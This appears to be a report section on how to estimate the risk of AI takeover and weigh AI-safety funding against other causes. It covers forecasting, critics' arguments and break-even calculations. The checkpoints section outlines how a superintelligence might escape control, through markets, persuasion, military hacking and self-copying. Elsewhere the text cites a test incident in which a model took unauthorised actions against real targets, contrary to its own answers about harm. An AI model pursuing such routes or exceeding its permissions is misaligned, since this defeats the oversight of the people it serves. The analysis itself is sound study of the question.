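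Probability estimates usually rest on how often similar events have happened. Insurers can price car accidents because millions of similar drivers have had them, but there seems to be no comparable set of past cases for the arrival of superintelligent AI. The worried forecasters drew on extinct mammals and the skeptical ones on the slow pace of history, and these different comparisons led them to very different estimates.

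A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to estimate the chance that it will hit the Earth, even if nothing like it has ever hit before. There is no equivalent theory for AI. Carlsmith's six premises help organize the question, but he assigns each one a probability by judgment, so the overall estimate he gets by multiplying them is also a judgment.

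The remaining basis for trusting an estimate is the forecaster's skill. Weather forecasters earn trust because people can compare thousands of their predictions with what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can test forecasters this way on rare and unprecedented events, and that the usual scoring methods barely penalize forecasters who overestimate small risks.

A forecaster could exaggerate every small risk a hundredfold and still keep an excellent record under the Brier score, a common scoring rule. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1%, a hundred times too high. The forecaster's average penalty rises by about 0.01², or 0.0001, which is about the same as the increase from saying 51% for the toss of a fair coin.

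Waiting would not help much either. Someone might start by giving the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% each a 50% chance of being right. If humanity survives AI until 2100, that person should raise the chance that the superforecasters were right to only 50.7%, because both groups thought survival very likely.

The argument is weaker against large estimates with near deadlines. If ten years pass without an AI takeover, someone who was equally undecided between Shlegeris's 35% and a skeptic's 0.1% should move to about 61% in favor of the skeptic. This would be far from proof, but it would still test the estimates, and Christiano's three-year forecast can be tested even sooner. People who make such forecasts risk their reputations, unlike people who forecast for 2100.

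Narayanan and Kapoor recommend government policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would still help if the risk were negligible. They oppose measures that only a high estimate could justify, such as restricting AI development.

The standard reply is that anyone with a budget has to estimate these risks, at least implicitly. Suppose a foundation has to choose between two grants of the same size. One would reduce the risk of AI takeover by a hundredth of its current level, and the other would reduce existential risk from pandemics by 0.001 percentage points. If the foundation wants to reduce existential risk as much as possible and picks the pandemic grant, it has acted as though takeover risk were below 0.1%. This is true even if its staff never wrote down an estimate and sincerely believe that none is worth having.

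This reply correctly shows that refusing to estimate is not neutral, and it gives a reason not to treat "too unreliable to use" as "close to zero". But it doesn't make any of the published estimates more reliable, and it gives no reason to prefer 20% to 0.12%. A funder who accepts it still has to decide how to treat estimates that far apart, including whether to average them.

The principle about democracy also applies less strongly to private donors. A foundation that pays for alignment research does not restrict anyone's freedom, so it does not need reasons that every citizen could accept. It can reasonably act on a contested judgment, as it would when funding an unproven vaccine. The principle applies again when the foundation funds campaigns to change the law, because the law would bind people who have not agreed to the foundation's estimate.

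## Three arguments against special funding for AI takeover risk

A funder can think an AI takeover is fairly likely and still decline to pay for work aimed specifically at preventing one. Critics in newspapers and magazines offer three main reasons: talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes; a catastrophe would require human error or malice, which people should be reducing anyway; and people will have chances to stop a dangerous AI system before it is too late. Swoboda and colleagues wrote out each argument as a list of premises and found all three unconvincing. One of these researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but readers can check the premises for themselves.

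### Distraction from present harms

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru considers the story that AI is an existential threat to be a diversion, spread by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell, who thinks extinction is very unlikely, says that focusing on it takes attention away from what matters now. Richard Seymour adds in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn about their own products are also telling the world how important those products are. Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant talk of the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse.

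Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, lets AI companies steer public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
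3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

There is little evidence that such talk caused the investment boom. AI executives have a lot of influence on AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives had similar influence while playing down the dangers of their products. This suggests the influence comes from money and position, whatever the message. AI companies also respond to present harms when their reputations are at stake. In 2024, for instance, Google took Gemini's image feature offline after it produced biased images, which Google's chief executive called "unacceptable".

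Swoboda and colleagues' evidence about politicians is that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. That example is now dated, since Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cites 2025 documents from the governors of California and New York as signs that policy is shifting toward catastrophic risk.

The critics' suspicion of AI companies is more reasonable than Swoboda and colleagues allow. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that companies lose nothing by warning about superintelligence, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. In 2023 several executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction, but no leading company joined the proposed pause, which would have cost them money. Still,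 a company's bad motives for mentioning a risk don't make the risk smaller, and they aren't evidence that such warnings draw attention away from present harms.

### The evidence on crowding out

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments testing whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. The experiments were run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news items about catastrophic risks from AI, others read five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

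The items about catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than existential ones throughout. In one experiment, ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and a larger experiment the next month found no drop.

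This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, though participants saw only five items, and only once. People can also rate two dangers as serious without giving anything up, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling what happens to funding and regulation.

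Extinction doesn't seem to dominate news coverage of AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examines 16,312 articles about AI's negative effects, from outlets in 27 countries. About half reported harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third reported legal and rights problems, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. Only 7% reported existential risks. But less than 2% reported environmental harms, which gives some support to critics who think those harms deserve more attention than extinction. A language model sorted the articles, with some mistakes, and nobody knows what journalists would have covered if they had never heard of AI takeover.

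The evidence from academic research is more mixed. Silva, a critic of AI safety, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213 a year, and their share stayed at about 5% to 7%. But at the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%.

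Silva mainly complains that safety researchers ignore racial harm. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. This is evidence of neglect within the safety field, but it doesn't show that the field took researchers or money from ethics. Very few of the safety papers are directly about takeover, either. Only 28 are mainly about control, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk, although some of the much larger body of work on understanding and training models should also help reduce takeover risk.

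Work on present harms still receives funding. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announces that ten American foundations will give that amount over five years to areas such as labor, education and democracy. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports some of the resulting awards. Concern about extinction didn't prevent this funding, though it could have kept the sums from being larger.

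### Trade-offs in a fixed budget

If a foundation has a fixed budget of $50 million a year and gives $10 million to research on takeover, it has $10 million less for everything else. That research may do little to reduce present harms, and removing bias from training data may do little to prevent a takeover. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field, so a grant to either safety or ethics research will seldom support the other indirectly.

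But money for takeover research might not otherwise go to work on present AI harms. According to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund devoted about 86% of its 2025 funding to AI and 7% to biosecurity. If it cut its AI grants, it might well spend the savings on preventing pandemics instead of reducing algorithmic bias. To show that takeover research takes money from work on present harms, a critic has to know what the funder would otherwise have supported.

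Richards and colleagues claim that giving priority to existential risk may weaken efforts against known harms, but not the reverse. With a fixed budget, however, money spent on known harms is also unavailable for existential risk. Loi and colleagues better explain why the trade-off might be one-sided. If a donor multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future people, the result outweighs any present harm. This is a serious objection to comparing grants that way, but it has less force against a donor who counts only people alive today or who limits how much of the budget any single calculation can determine.

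If the distraction argument were sound, it would justify cutting grants for publicity, such as campaigns about extinction and lobbying for laws that apply only to future AI, but not grants for technical research that the public never hears about. A funder who wants to move the research money to present harms needs to show that it would do more good there.

### Human frailty

Loi and colleagues also describe how present harms might lead to existential ones. Violations of human rights could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against threats to everyone. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe from misalignment. If they are right, ordinary work on rights and institutions also reduces existential risk, and a funder may not need a separate program for AI takeover.

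Swoboda and colleagues call the general version of this idea the argument from human frailty. By frailty they mean the ordinary limits of people and organizations, including ignorance, bias, recklessness and selfishness. Developers may test a system badly, users may trust it too much, and regulators may serve the wrong interests. The argument has four premises:

1. AI poses an existential risk only if some human frailty contributes.
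2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. People have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
4. If people can reduce the risk in this way, and have other reasons to do so, there is little need to devote significant resources to takeover scenarios.

It follows that there is little need for dedicated resources.

The opening premise is hard to test. If several research groups each behave responsibly but someone combines their results into something dangerous, defenders of the argument can call the failure to coordinate a frailty. If every such failure counts, frailty contributes to every harm that technology has caused. The premise is then true by definition and doesn't help a funder choose which failures to work on.

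A condition can be necessary for a disaster and still be a poor target for prevention. House fires need oxygen, but we don't usually prevent them by removing oxygen from the air. Some frailties may be almost as hard to remove. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who think people can't adequately monitor AI with general human-level ability. They add that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that at least one leading group of experts must be badly wrong. This is a reason to doubt that better institutions would judge the danger correctly.

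People should reduce recklessness and strengthen institutions for other reasons, but the last premise is mistaken because this general work can reduce takeover risk without removing the need for dedicated projects. Suppose the risk of takeover is 3%, and better institutions would reduce it to 2%. A project that removed a tenth of the remaining risk would then reduce it by 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.3. That makes the project a third less valuable, which might be enough to change a close decision. There would be "little need" for such projects only if institutional work removed nearly all the risk, or reduced it much more cheaply.

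Funders may also need specialists to find out which weaknesses matter. The July 2026 incident with Mythos 5 was partly an ordinary lapse, since the UK AI Security Institute had given the model open internet access. But researchers had to replay the scenario to discover how far the model's actions departed from its own answers about harm. A general program on responsible technology would probably not have run that test.

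If the argument from human frailty were sound, it would justify cutting funding for research that is useful only against takeover, such as work on detecting AI systems that deceive their overseers. Funders would spend the money on things like liability rules, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, so a foundation could accept the argument without spending less on AI.

### Checkpoints

Richards and colleagues give a different reason not to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. They argue that an AI system could not destroy humanity without first passing through stages that people would notice and could block.

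In nature, they write, one species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting it or by changing its environment. AI can't yet do any of these on its own. People supply its electricity and chips, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only if machines had taken over everything from mining and shipping to building power plants and laying internet cables. It could kill on a large scale if governments gave it control of weapons of mass destruction, but people could refuse to do that. People also control the growth of AI's energy use, because they build the data centers. If an AI system tried to get around these limits by manipulating people, better public understanding and software tools could help, as they do against email scams.

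The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly says that the way to deal with a malevolent and all-powerful computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would notice if an AI system were trying to kill them, and would turn it off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, the premises are that a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints and that people could intervene at each one. The conclusion is that people are *able* to prevent the catastrophe. It doesn't follow that funders can wait, because people would also have to recognize a checkpoint when they reached it, be willing to act, and have enough time left for new research to be useful.

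Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint after superintelligence would help much. Such a system could make money in financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. Much of this follows from defining superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything, including persuasion. A system only somewhat better than people might fail, in which case the later checkpoints could still save people. But it would be rash to depend on them, so what people do beforehand matters more.

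#### Which checkpoints are already behind us?

The table below lists the stages that Richards and colleagues describe and adds two that recent events suggest: AI that does much of the work of improving AI, and AI that attacks real targets without permission.

| Stage | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Building more data centers for AI | Passed repeatedly, by human choice |
| AI does much of the work of improving AI | Arguably passed at leading companies |
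| AI attacks real targets without permission | Passed in a test, with no real-world harm |
| AI surpasses people at almost all mental tasks | Not publicly known to have happened |
| AI controls weapons of mass destruction | Not publicly known to have happened |
| Machines run the whole economy | Not passed |

The stages that people have arguably passed are mostly in software. Not having reached the physical stages that Richards and colleagues emphasize, especially a fully automated economy, still protects people from extinction, though less so from a takeover.

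It is hard to tell when a checkpoint has been reached. METR, for example, could say only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Swoboda and colleagues add that AI models sometimes gain new abilities unexpectedly, and that explanations of a model's inner workings can be plausible but false. People may also disagree about what a warning means, since resolving even the best cruxes the Forecasting Research Institute found would have left worried people and skeptics in wide disagreement.

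Companies do respond to some warnings, as when OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training. Slowing some training is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development, which no leading company agreed to do in 2023. That refusal is weaker evidence than it seems of how companies would respond to clearer warnings, because there was little direct sign that the models of the time were dangerous. But competition will probably be at least as strong when the warnings are clearer, because the models will also be worth more.

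#### How long does it take to build a field?

Silva counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, an eightfold increase. This growth offers some support for waiting, because it suggests that researchers can move into a subject quickly once it attracts attention and money.

But the newcomers had earlier work to build on. Roytburg and Miller trace the field's technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016. Four years later, the ten conferences Silva studied accepted only 34 safety papers, though Silva's definition of safety is narrow and excludes much related work on reliability. Growth in the field also doesn't guarantee more of the work a funder needs. The 28 papers on topics such as control and deception are the total for all six years.

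Waiting makes sense if the warning comes early enough for research to help. Suppose research takes five years to produce useful results. If a clear sign appears ten years before the danger, a funder can hold the money until then and pay for research on AI systems that exist, rather than on guesses about future ones. If the sign appears only three years before, the research will finish two years late. Waiting is therefore reasonable for a skeptic who expects AI to displace people only after several centuries, but not for someone who expects it within a decade.

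If the checkpoints argument were sound, it would justify postponing large programs that matter only once superintelligence is close, such as research on controlling systems far more capable than people. It would not justify cutting everything, and Richards and colleagues want some research on existential risk to continue. It would strengthen the case for independent tests of AI models, public reporting of incidents, and agreements about what companies must do when a model crosses a threshold. Richards and colleagues note that society spends little on preventing asteroid strikes because they are improbable. Astronomers can judge that probability because they track actual asteroids, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI.

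## How low the AI risk must be before another cause wins

A funder choosing between an AI grant and a pandemic grant doesn't need to know the exact probability of an AI catastrophe. It is enough to know whether that probability is above or below a certain figure, which a short calculation can supply. The calculation starts from the expected value of a grant:

Value of a grant = probability of the catastrophe × share of that risk removed × value of what is saved

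The share removed is the grant's tractability, and the value saved depends on whether the donor counts future generations.

### The break-even probability

In an invented example, a foundation has $100 million and two proposals. It puts the existential risk from pandemics at 1%, and the first proposal would remove 1% of that risk. The second would remove 0.5% of the existential risk from AI. Either catastrophe would destroy the same value, so the comparison depends only on the size of each risk and the share each proposal would remove.

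The pandemic grant lowers the total risk by 0.01 percentage points. The AI grant removes 0.5% of the AI risk, which is also 0.01 points if that risk is 2%. The two projects therefore look equally valuable at an AI risk estimate of 2%, the break-even probability.

| AI risk | Risk the AI grant removes | Compared with the pandemic grant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 points | Five times better |
| 2% | 0.01 points | Equal |
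| 0.4% | 0.002 points | Five times worse |

The general formula is:

Break-even AI risk = rival risk × (share the rival grant removes ÷ share the AI grant removes) × (value the rival grant saves ÷ value the AI grant saves)

The terms on the right matter as much as the AI risk. If the AI grant removed only 0.1% of the AI risk, the break-even would rise to 10%. The break-even can also depend on the donor's ethics. If the donor counts only people alive today, and expects the pandemic to kill everyone but an AI takeover to kill half of them, preventing the takeover would save half as many lives. The break-even would then double to 4%. A grantmaker can publish thresholds for its AI risk estimate in advance, as the Future Fund did in 2022.

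Comparing one forecaster's AI estimate with another's pandemic estimate can mislead. The next table keeps the invented grants but takes both estimates from the same source, either Ord or the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Each pandemic estimate is the sum of the estimates for natural and engineered pandemics.

| Estimates | AI risk | Pandemic risk | Break-even AI risk | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
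| Ord, existential catastrophe | 10% | 3.3% | 6.7% | AI, by 1.5 times |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.012% | 0.024% | AI, by 16 times |
| Superforecasters, over 10% of people die | 2.13% | 1.8% | 3.6% | Pandemics, by 1.7 times |

The superforecasters think AI is much less likely to cause extinction than Ord does, but their estimates favor the AI grant much more strongly than his do, because they think pandemics are even less likely to cause extinction. So someone who is skeptical of every existential risk has no particular reason to move money from AI to biosecurity. They may have a reason to leave both fields, because by the superforecasters' estimates a $100 million AI grant would reduce extinction risk by only about 0.002 percentage points, and vaccinating children might do more good.

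### Averaging over views

Most funders are unsure which forecasters to believe. Suppose a funder is 80% sure that the AI risk is 0.1% and 20% sure that it is 10%. The average is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.08%, which is just above the break-even point. The AI grant is therefore slightly better, even though the funder thinks the skeptics are probably right, because the 10% estimate contributes 96% of the average.

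This average is the right one if the weights reflect how likely each view is to be correct. The grant's value rises in proportion to the risk, so a 20% chance of a large benefit counts for a fifth of that benefit. Using the funder's median estimate (0.1%) or a geometric mean (0.25%), which averages the orders of magnitude, would make the pandemic grant look much better, but only by giving the worried view less influence than its 20% weight implies.

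Two groups debated AI risk for eight weeks in 2023 and ended with estimates of 0.12% and 20%. By the same arithmetic, a funder who gave the skeptics' estimate 90% weight and the other estimate 10% would still get an average of 2.1%.

The AI grant's lead is too small to justify much confidence, because the pandemic grant wins if the funder's weight on the 10% view drops from 20% to 19%. At 2.08%, the funder can sensibly treat the two grants as about equally good and let other considerations decide.

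If the funder could learn which view was correct before spending the money, the expected reduction in risk would rise from 0.0104 to 0.018 percentage points, because the money would go to AI only if the risk were actually 10%. But the search for cruxes found few questions whose answers would change either side's view much by 2030, so the funder can't get most of that gain for now.

### When averaging misleads

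Averaging can let an improbable view with enormous stakes determine the whole budget. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley write that if losing all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, even a minuscule cut in existential risk could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. A government that accepted this might build sealed underground colonies to restart civilization, and pay for them by cutting pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments can't base policy on this argument, because most citizens care only to a limited extent whether future generations exist.

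In the example, though, neither the 20% weight nor the 10% risk is tiny. The chance that the money makes the difference is tiny, about 1 in 10,000, but it is just as small for the pandemic grant, so a donor who refuses to gamble on such odds should turn down both. The objection is much stronger against someone who gives a 0.1% weight to a high estimate and then multiplies it by trillions of future lives. A cap on how much of the budget one calculation can determine would protect that donor.

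The 10% view may also be biased upward, because worried people are more likely to study AI risk. If correcting for this bias lowers it to 5%, the funder's average drops to 1.08% and the pandemic grant becomes nearly twice as good. A funder who compares many causes will also tend to pick one whose value is overestimated, because overestimated causes rank higher.

These reasons justify lowering an estimate but not ignoring it, and they apply to pandemic specialists too. Bias can also make estimates too low, as it did when forecasters underestimated AI progress. A funder who halves the AI figure to correct for bias but leaves the pandemic figure unchanged needs a reason for treating them differently.

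A more serious problem is that people who disagree about the risk often disagree about what money can do. Someone who puts the AI risk at 10% may do so because alignment looks very hard, in which case a research grant would remove a smaller share of the risk. Suppose the $100 million removes 0.5% of the risk if the skeptics are right but only 0.1% if the worried people are right. The expected reduction is then:

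0.8 × 0.1% × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% × 0.1% = 0.0024 percentage points

The pandemic grant is now about four times better, although the average AI risk is still 2.08%. The funder has to average the product of risk and tractability, because averaging the risk first and then multiplying it by a typical tractability gives the wrong answer whenever the two are correlated.

In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens (2024) explains why pessimism can reduce the value of research. Contributing to the prevention of an existential catastrophe is like voting, because a contribution matters only if it tips the result. Dickens's median guess was that solving alignment would cost about $100 billion, but that people would spend only about $1 billion. If both figures were certain, another donation would be useless. Because both are very uncertain, a donation has value from the chance that spending will turn out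 to be close to the amount needed.

Dickens responded by staying in AI but moving to policy. In a rough model with numbers that Dickens calls made up, a donation to policy work did about three times as much good as one to technical research. The ratio exceeded 1,000 with somewhat more pessimistic inputs, but research did more good when the odds of solving alignment without government help were close to even. Dickens had decided to fund policy before building the model, so it illustrates the reasoning more than it supports the conclusion. It does show that a higher AI risk estimate can make a particular AI grant less valuable.

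### Diminishing returns

The formula treats each grant as a single choice and ignores diminishing returns. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems. If a field has received total resources R, its benefits are roughly

B = k × log(R) + c

where k and c are constants. As in 80,000 Hours' framework, each doubling of resources then brings the same extra benefit, and the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/R.

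Some of the evidence comes from the history of science. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries accumulated at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns predict. American approvals of new drugs show the same pattern, though there may be other reasons for it. Cotton-Barratt calls the logarithmic law a first approximation and expects it to fail in very young fields, where returns may be higher than it predicts, and in very old ones, where they may be lower. One study of research contributors found roughly logarithmic growth in mature fields but growth with the square root of resources in new ones.

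Suppose doubling the resources for either cause removes the same share of its risk. The value of the next dollar for each cause is then proportional to that cause's risk divided by the money it already has. The best division makes this value equal for both causes, since otherwise moving a dollar between them would do more good. The budgets should therefore be proportional to the risks. If returns instead follow the square root of spending, the budgets should be proportional to the *squares* of the risks, which concentrates the money on the larger risk. The table shows the best share for AI when the pandemic risk is 1%.

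| AI risk | AI share, logarithmic returns | AI share, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 2% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.4% | 29% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% |

With logarithmic returns, skepticism about AI risk changes how money should be divided, but both causes still get some. Someone who thinks AI is a tenth as dangerous as pandemics should still want it to get about a tenth as much money as pandemics do. If AI risk is also harder to reduce, its share falls just as it would if the risk were proportionally lower. If returns diminish faster than logarithmically, the best division is more even than the one in the table, although one contributor to a discussion of *Against much financial risk tolerance* doubts that philanthropic returns diminish that fast.

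These shares apply to all funders' combined spending, not to each funder's budget. Suppose a foundation thinks AI and pandemics deserve equal money, and other funders already spend $1.8 billion on AI and $600 million on pandemics. The foundation should give its entire $100 million to pandemics. If other funders spent almost nothing on AI, even a skeptic who thought AI deserved only 9% of the total might give only to AI. So a funder's grants can be a poor guide to its opinion of the risk.

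Spending on AI safety has grown quickly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice and exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety research. The 2026 figure also includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has allocated to catastrophic risks in general.

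If a field's total resources triple and nothing else changes, the next dollar removes a third as much risk, and a break-even probability of 2% becomes 6%. A funder could then have good reason to switch from AI to pandemics while remaining just as worried about AI. The effect so far is probably smaller than the annual figures suggest, because the law applies to all the resources a field has ever received, not just one year's. More capable AI may also have made safety research more productive, for example by giving researchers better systems to study. But the trend could continue, and *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) warns that a "funding shock" may be coming.

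### Resilient foods against AI safety

The most direct published comparison is between AI safety and resilient foods, which people could produce without normal sunlight after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. They include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fiber, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) uses a model with ranges instead of single figures for the uncertain inputs, run tens of thousands of times.

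One version draws on a survey by the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a nonprofit that works on resilient foods. Eight of the 32 researchers surveyed replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with the nonprofit, and two were authors of the paper. The other version, labeled "expert", uses the judgment of Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's authors.

| Average input | Survey version | Expert version |
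|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of humanity's long-term potential if it happens | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the food program prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of the program | About $100 million | $40 million |

Both versions use the same assumptions about AI: the existential risk averages just over 5%, about 500 safety researchers will be at work when dangerous systems arrive, doubling the total work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes, and funding one researcher's career costs $6 million. The comparison is with AI safety after it has received $3 billion, and it assumes logarithmic returns.

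| Spending on resilient foods | Survey version: advantage over AI safety | Expert version: advantage over AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times (98% confidence) | 100 times (99%) |
| Average dollar of the program | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 3 to 4 times (93%) |

The percentages are the modeled probability that a dollar spent on resilient foods does more good than a dollar spent on AI safety. In the survey version, the AI risk would have to be about 30%, instead of 5%, for AI safety to match the 100 millionth dollar spent on foods. Matching the *next* dollar spent on foods would take an impossible risk of more than 100%, so that result holds even for readers who aren't skeptical about AI. It arises mostly because resilient foods were so neglected. People had spent less than $1 million directly on them, when AI safety was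 expected to receive billions.

That is also the least reliable part of the result, because Cotton-Barratt's law is weakest at the start of a field. An evaluator for the Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, raised this problem when assessing *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. If a program has to spend about $86 million before it produces a usable food, the first dollar may be worth nothing on its own. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that early research and planning cost little and already raise the chance of success.

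The evaluator also criticized the lack of a discount rate and thought the cost implausibly low for a program that would prevent so much harm. The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low. If the program cost ten times as much for the same benefit, its average dollar's advantage would fall from 20 times to 2 times in the survey version and disappear in the expert version.

The comparison also depends heavily on how badly a nuclear war would damage the long-term future. Ord has put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5% and the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, which implies that such a war would have about a 2% chance of being an existential catastrophe. Using 2% instead of Sandberg's 7% would cut the value of the food program to less than a third and remove nearly all of the 100 millionth dollar's advantage in the expert version.

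Denkenberger and colleagues found that three inputs had to take pessimistic values at once before AI safety beat the next dollar spent on resilient foods in the survey version of their model, and five in the expert version. This is a helpful check on the inputs, but not on the model's structure, such as its assumption of logarithmic returns. The model is good evidence that a funder worried about AI should also want someone to spend a few million dollars on resilient foods. It is much weaker evidence for spending the 100 millionth dollar there. Denkenberger and colleagues told the Unjournal that they weren't trying to take money away from AI safety.

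The companion model in *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* compares AI safety with preparing for a disaster that disables industry. It gives only 50% to 88% confidence that spending about $40 million on such preparations would do more good than spending it on AI safety. The paper concludes that AI safety is the more important problem and deserves more money in total, but that some money should go to the preparations now.

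### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their calculation to see whether preventing catastrophes is still worth the cost. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider a ten-year package of American government measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They cost it at up to $400 billion and assume that it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation runs as follows:

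1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, a global catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of them, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
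5. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The package passes a cost-benefit test even with no weight on future generations or other countries. With the paper's preferred estimate of a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than five times the costs.

The 0.1-point reduction is the weakest assumption, because the only argument given for it is that the package could plausibly achieve a reduction that small. If we count only the benefits to Americans alive today, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.08 points, so this cautious version of the calculation has little room for error.

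Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, a very small share of their proposed spending, most of which goes to biosecurity. On their figures, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.002 percentage points. If the AI program cut the chance that AI kills 5 billion people by a hundredth, it would be worth the money whenever that chance was above about 0.2% for the decade. Ord's estimate of 10% for the century corresponds to about 1% a decade, well above this threshold, but it includes takeovers that leave most people alive. Shulman and Thornley use it as if every AI catastrophe would kill billions.

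In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from the usual American valuation of about $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

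The baseline model assumes a 1% chance that AI causes extinction in about ten years. It also assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The model gives no weight to future generations.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
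| Money can eliminate only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs. The average is not a recommendation, because a society has to choose one level of spending before it knows which inputs are correct.

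Those zeros give another break-even probability. In the model, spending is worthwhile only if its effectiveness, multiplied by what people would pay to remove the risk that money can eliminate, is more than 1. Jones's approximation gives 3 for the baseline. The product rises in proportion to the risk, so it reaches 1 at a risk of about 0.33%, though the exact formula puts the break-even closer to 0.24%. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is only about 0.05% a decade. Under Jones's other baseline assumptions, someone who accepted their figure would spend nothing, while someone who put the risk at 1% would spend nearly a sixth of GDP.

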